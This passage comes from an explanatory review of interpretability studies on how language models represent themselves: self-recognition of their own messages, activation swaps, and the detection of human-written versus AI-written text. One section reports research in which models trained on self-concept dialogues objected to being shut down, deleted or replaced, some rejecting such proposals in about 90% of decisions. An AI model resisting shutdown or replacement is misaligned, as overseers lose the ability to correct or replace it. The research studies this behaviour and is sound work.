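where $D_{US}$ is the distance between the hidden states of the user and system versions, and $D_{AU}$ and $D_{AS}$ are the distances from the assistant version to each of them. With distances of 2, 4 and 5, $R_A$ is 2/4.5, or about 0.44. They calculated the same ratio for the other roles and counted a layer as carrying the index if $R_A$ was the smallest in at least 80% of 75 held-out texts. This happens exactly when the user and system versions are closer to each other than either is to the assistant version. A model needed one such layer beyond the first third of its depth.

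Thirteen of the 25 models met this standard, which alone isn't very strong evidence. One of three roles usually stands apart from the other two, so the assistant role would do so about a third of the time by chance, and each model has dozens of layers where this could happen.

Other results support this finding. In Qwen3.8-27B, the assistant version was distinct from the user and system versions at all 64 layers. The role also affected models' next-token predictions within the message. In models with self-reference, the difference in predictions between the assistant version and the nearer of the other two was about five times the difference between the user and system versions. In models with neither property, it was only about half the user-system difference.

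Li and colleagues then asked the models who had written the message: the model itself, the user or the system. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with a probability of 0.77 for its own messages and at most 0.07 for the others. Seven models recognised their own messages, and all seven had a self-index. Six had the index without recognising their messages, and twelve had neither. If the two properties were unrelated, all seven would fall among the thirteen by chance with a probability of

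$$\binom{13}{7} \Big/ \binom{25}{7} \approx 0.004$$

This calculation treats the models as independent, although several come from the same developer. The standard for recognition was also lenient, since a model only had to label its own messages as its own 10 percentage points more often than it did anyone else's. In the later editing tests, EXAONE-4.0.1-32B passed by labelling 24% of its own messages and 5% of the user's as its own.

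The result can also depend on context. Gemma-4-31B had no self-index when the message opened the conversation, but it had one, and recognised its own messages, when the message answered a user's request.

### Removing and adding the mark

To test whether the model relies on the mark, Li and colleagues found the eight directions at each layer along which the assistant and user versions of a text differed most. They then swapped the two versions' values along these directions, as in the narrow swap described earlier. Giving the model's own message the values of a user message removes the mark, and the reverse swap adds it to the user message.

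They did this in six models, one of them both with and without written reasoning. The table shows five of the seven cases. The last three columns give the share of the original gap between the model's own message and the user's message that each edit closed:

| Model | Says "you" for its own message | Says "you" for the user's message | Removing the mark | Adding the mark | Removing random directions |
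|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning | 80% | 4% | 100% | 65% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99% | 0% | 97% | 52% | −1% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 41% | 9% | 130% | 126% | 36% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 24% | 5% | 90% | 103% | 21% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 38% | 0% | 100% | 9% | −2% |

In all seven cases, removing the mark reduced "you" answers for the model's own messages to 7% or less. Adding it increased "you" answers for user messages, though the effect in GLM-5.3-Flash was small. The models still correctly answered at least 93% of questions about the last number in the message or the product of two numbers, so the edits didn't cause general damage.

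Random directions are a weak control for narrow swaps, but in four of the cases Li and colleagues also used a better one, swapping values between the user and system versions. This raised "you" answers by at most 10 percentage points, so disturbing the role information wasn't enough to make the models claim a message as their own.

The models were also tested on a game in which they are never asked who wrote a message. In one message, the writer claims to have thought of a secret number. The model should tell the other player to start guessing if it wrote that message itself, and should make a guess if the user wrote it. Some models couldn't play properly, which left nine combinations of model, mode and instructions.

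Li and colleagues emphasise that no edit moved a model's role in the wrong direction and that at least one edit per combination had the predicted effect. However, the size of the effect varied widely. Removing the mark changed the role in every game for gpt-oss-120b but in none for Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning, even though the same kind of edit had eliminated "you" answers. Qwen3.8-27B probably has another way to determine its role in the game, since the edits left the message's role header unchanged and the role was still available to later tokens from there.

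The mark may also partly represent formatting. Qwen3.8-27B's chat format adds an empty reasoning block to the assistant's messages. When Li and colleagues removed this block and the model answered without reasoning, it answered "you" for its own messages 10% of the time, down from 79%. The assistant version was distinct at only nine layers, all in the first fifth of the model, so it no longer met the standard for a self-index.

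Formatting can't fully explain these results. With written reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B still recognised 63% of its own messages without the block. When Li and colleagues hid the extra formatting from the gpt-oss models, recognition fell from 77% to 61% in one and from 97% to 94% in the other. Two other models had a self-index even though their formats add nothing to the assistant's messages.

This is unusually good evidence that models' answers depend on an encoding that a researcher can locate and change. But the models encode something closer to "this message came from the assistant's side of the conversation" than to a rich concept of self.

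### What a model means by "I"

In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) asked what happens when a model learns a particular account of what it is. They trained five models on short dialogues that identified "I" with the model's weights, the process currently running, its family of models, its goal or its preferences, making separate versions for each account. The 1,200 dialogues contained no stated wishes or value judgments.

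They then presented situations in which someone proposed to end one of these things. Each version became more likely to object when the proposal targeted whatever it had learned to identify with:

| What "I" refers to | Increase in objections to ending it | Says an identical copy "is me" |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | +45 points | 70% |
| Running process | +52 points | 0% |
| Model family | +27 points | 39% |
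| Goal | +8 points | 80% |
| Preferences | +24 points | 83% |

Objections to the other proposals fell in 14 of 20 comparisons, so the models didn't simply become more protective of everything. Many of the answers were also logically consistent. The versions that identified with their weights usually opposed deleting them, but they approved a shutdown in 74% of their decisions if an identical copy would take over, compared with 18% if an unrelated model would. The versions that identified with the running process rejected both proposals in about 90% of their decisions, as their definition of self implies.

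This is behavioural coherence of the kind discussed earlier, though in response to a definition the researchers supplied. Hao and Ho didn't measure hidden states. They used forced choices about hypothetical situations and one training run per version, and they acknowledge that the choices may not predict what a model would actually do.

The two studies measure different things that they both call "self". Gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next were tested in both studies, and each recognised its own messages in the tests by Li and colleagues. But before the extra training, Hao and Ho's five models called an identical copy "me" in fewer than 1% of answers on average. A model can evidently recognise its own messages without treating a copy as itself.

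A researcher could connect the two studies by training a probe to predict whether the model says that a copy "is me", then testing it on proposals to delete the model's weights or replace its goal. If the probe also worked there, the researcher could swap values along its direction to test whether one encoding affects all of these answers.

### Human-written and AI-written texts

The closest existing work on the concept of a human is about whether a human or an AI wrote a text. *Represented but misread* (2026) used human-written and AI-written versions of German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. The hidden states could be used to tell the two apart, but so could ordinary features of vocabulary and style.

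The models' answers didn't reflect this information when the researchers asked them directly whether a human or an AI had written a text. The paper measures this with $d'$, the distance between the average judgments of two groups in units of their spread:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{AI}} - \mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{AI}}$ and $\mu_{\text{human}}$ are the average judgments of how AI-like each group of texts is, and $\sigma$ is their common standard deviation. If $d'$ is 0, the model can't separate the groups. Several models had a negative $d'$, so they tended to judge the AI-written texts as more human than the human-written ones.

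A tendency to answer "human" can't explain a negative $d'$. The calculation used the relative probabilities of the two answers, not just the chosen one, so a tendency that shifts every judgment by the same amount leaves $d'$ unchanged. The difference between the texts therefore seems to affect the answers, but in the wrong direction. The paper attributes such misreadings to post-training, which changes how models use what they represent.

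The 103 newspaper segments came from only 14 articles, and the 300 chat messages from 61 human originals, so the samples were smaller than those counts suggest. More importantly, a model can recognise AI-written prose without having a concept of a human being. It can also distinguish the user's messages from the assistant's without one, since a user can be another program.

### What a study of the concept of a human would need

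A study would have to compare humans with several kinds of non-human. Suppose the first number in a hidden state marks whether a being is biological, and the second whether it uses language. One probe learns from humans and AIs and uses only the first number, with $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = -0.5$. Another learns from humans and dogs and uses only the second, with $w = (0, 1)$ and $b = -0.5$. A probe fitted to all three uses $w = (1, 1)$ and $b = -1.5$:

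| Being | Hidden state | Human–AI probe | Human–dog probe | Joint probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | (1, 1) | Human | Human | Human |
| AI assistant | (0, 1) | Not human | Human | Not human |
| Dog | (1, 0) | Human | Not human | Not human |
| Talking alien in a story | (1, 1) | Human | Human | Human |
| Newborn baby | (1, 0) | Human | Not human | Not human |

The joint probe correctly classifies every kind of being in its training data, but it detects living things that talk rather than humans, so it gets the alien and the baby wrong. The test items should therefore include non-humans that resemble people and humans who lack typical abilities, such as unconscious patients.

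To build matched items, a researcher could introduce the being in one sentence and keep the rest of the scene identical. The pronouns should be the same for every being, and the scenes should appear in several contexts, such as news reports, stories and chats. Reading a later token would prevent the probe from detecting the word "nurse" or "robot" at that position, although the activation there could still encode the word.

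To test behaviour, the researcher could ask the model whether the being is human, then ask questions whose answers depend on whether it is, such as whether it could legally marry or serve on a jury. The answers should be consistent with each other and stay the same across contexts. Fictional worlds need separate labels, because a story can allow an alien to marry.

To test whether the model relies on this encoding, the researcher could swap the values along the probe's direction between the human and AI versions of a scene. If it does, its answer about marriage should change, but its answer about where the scene takes place should not. As a control, the researcher could swap the values between a nurse and a teacher. Both are human, so the answer about marriage should stay the same.
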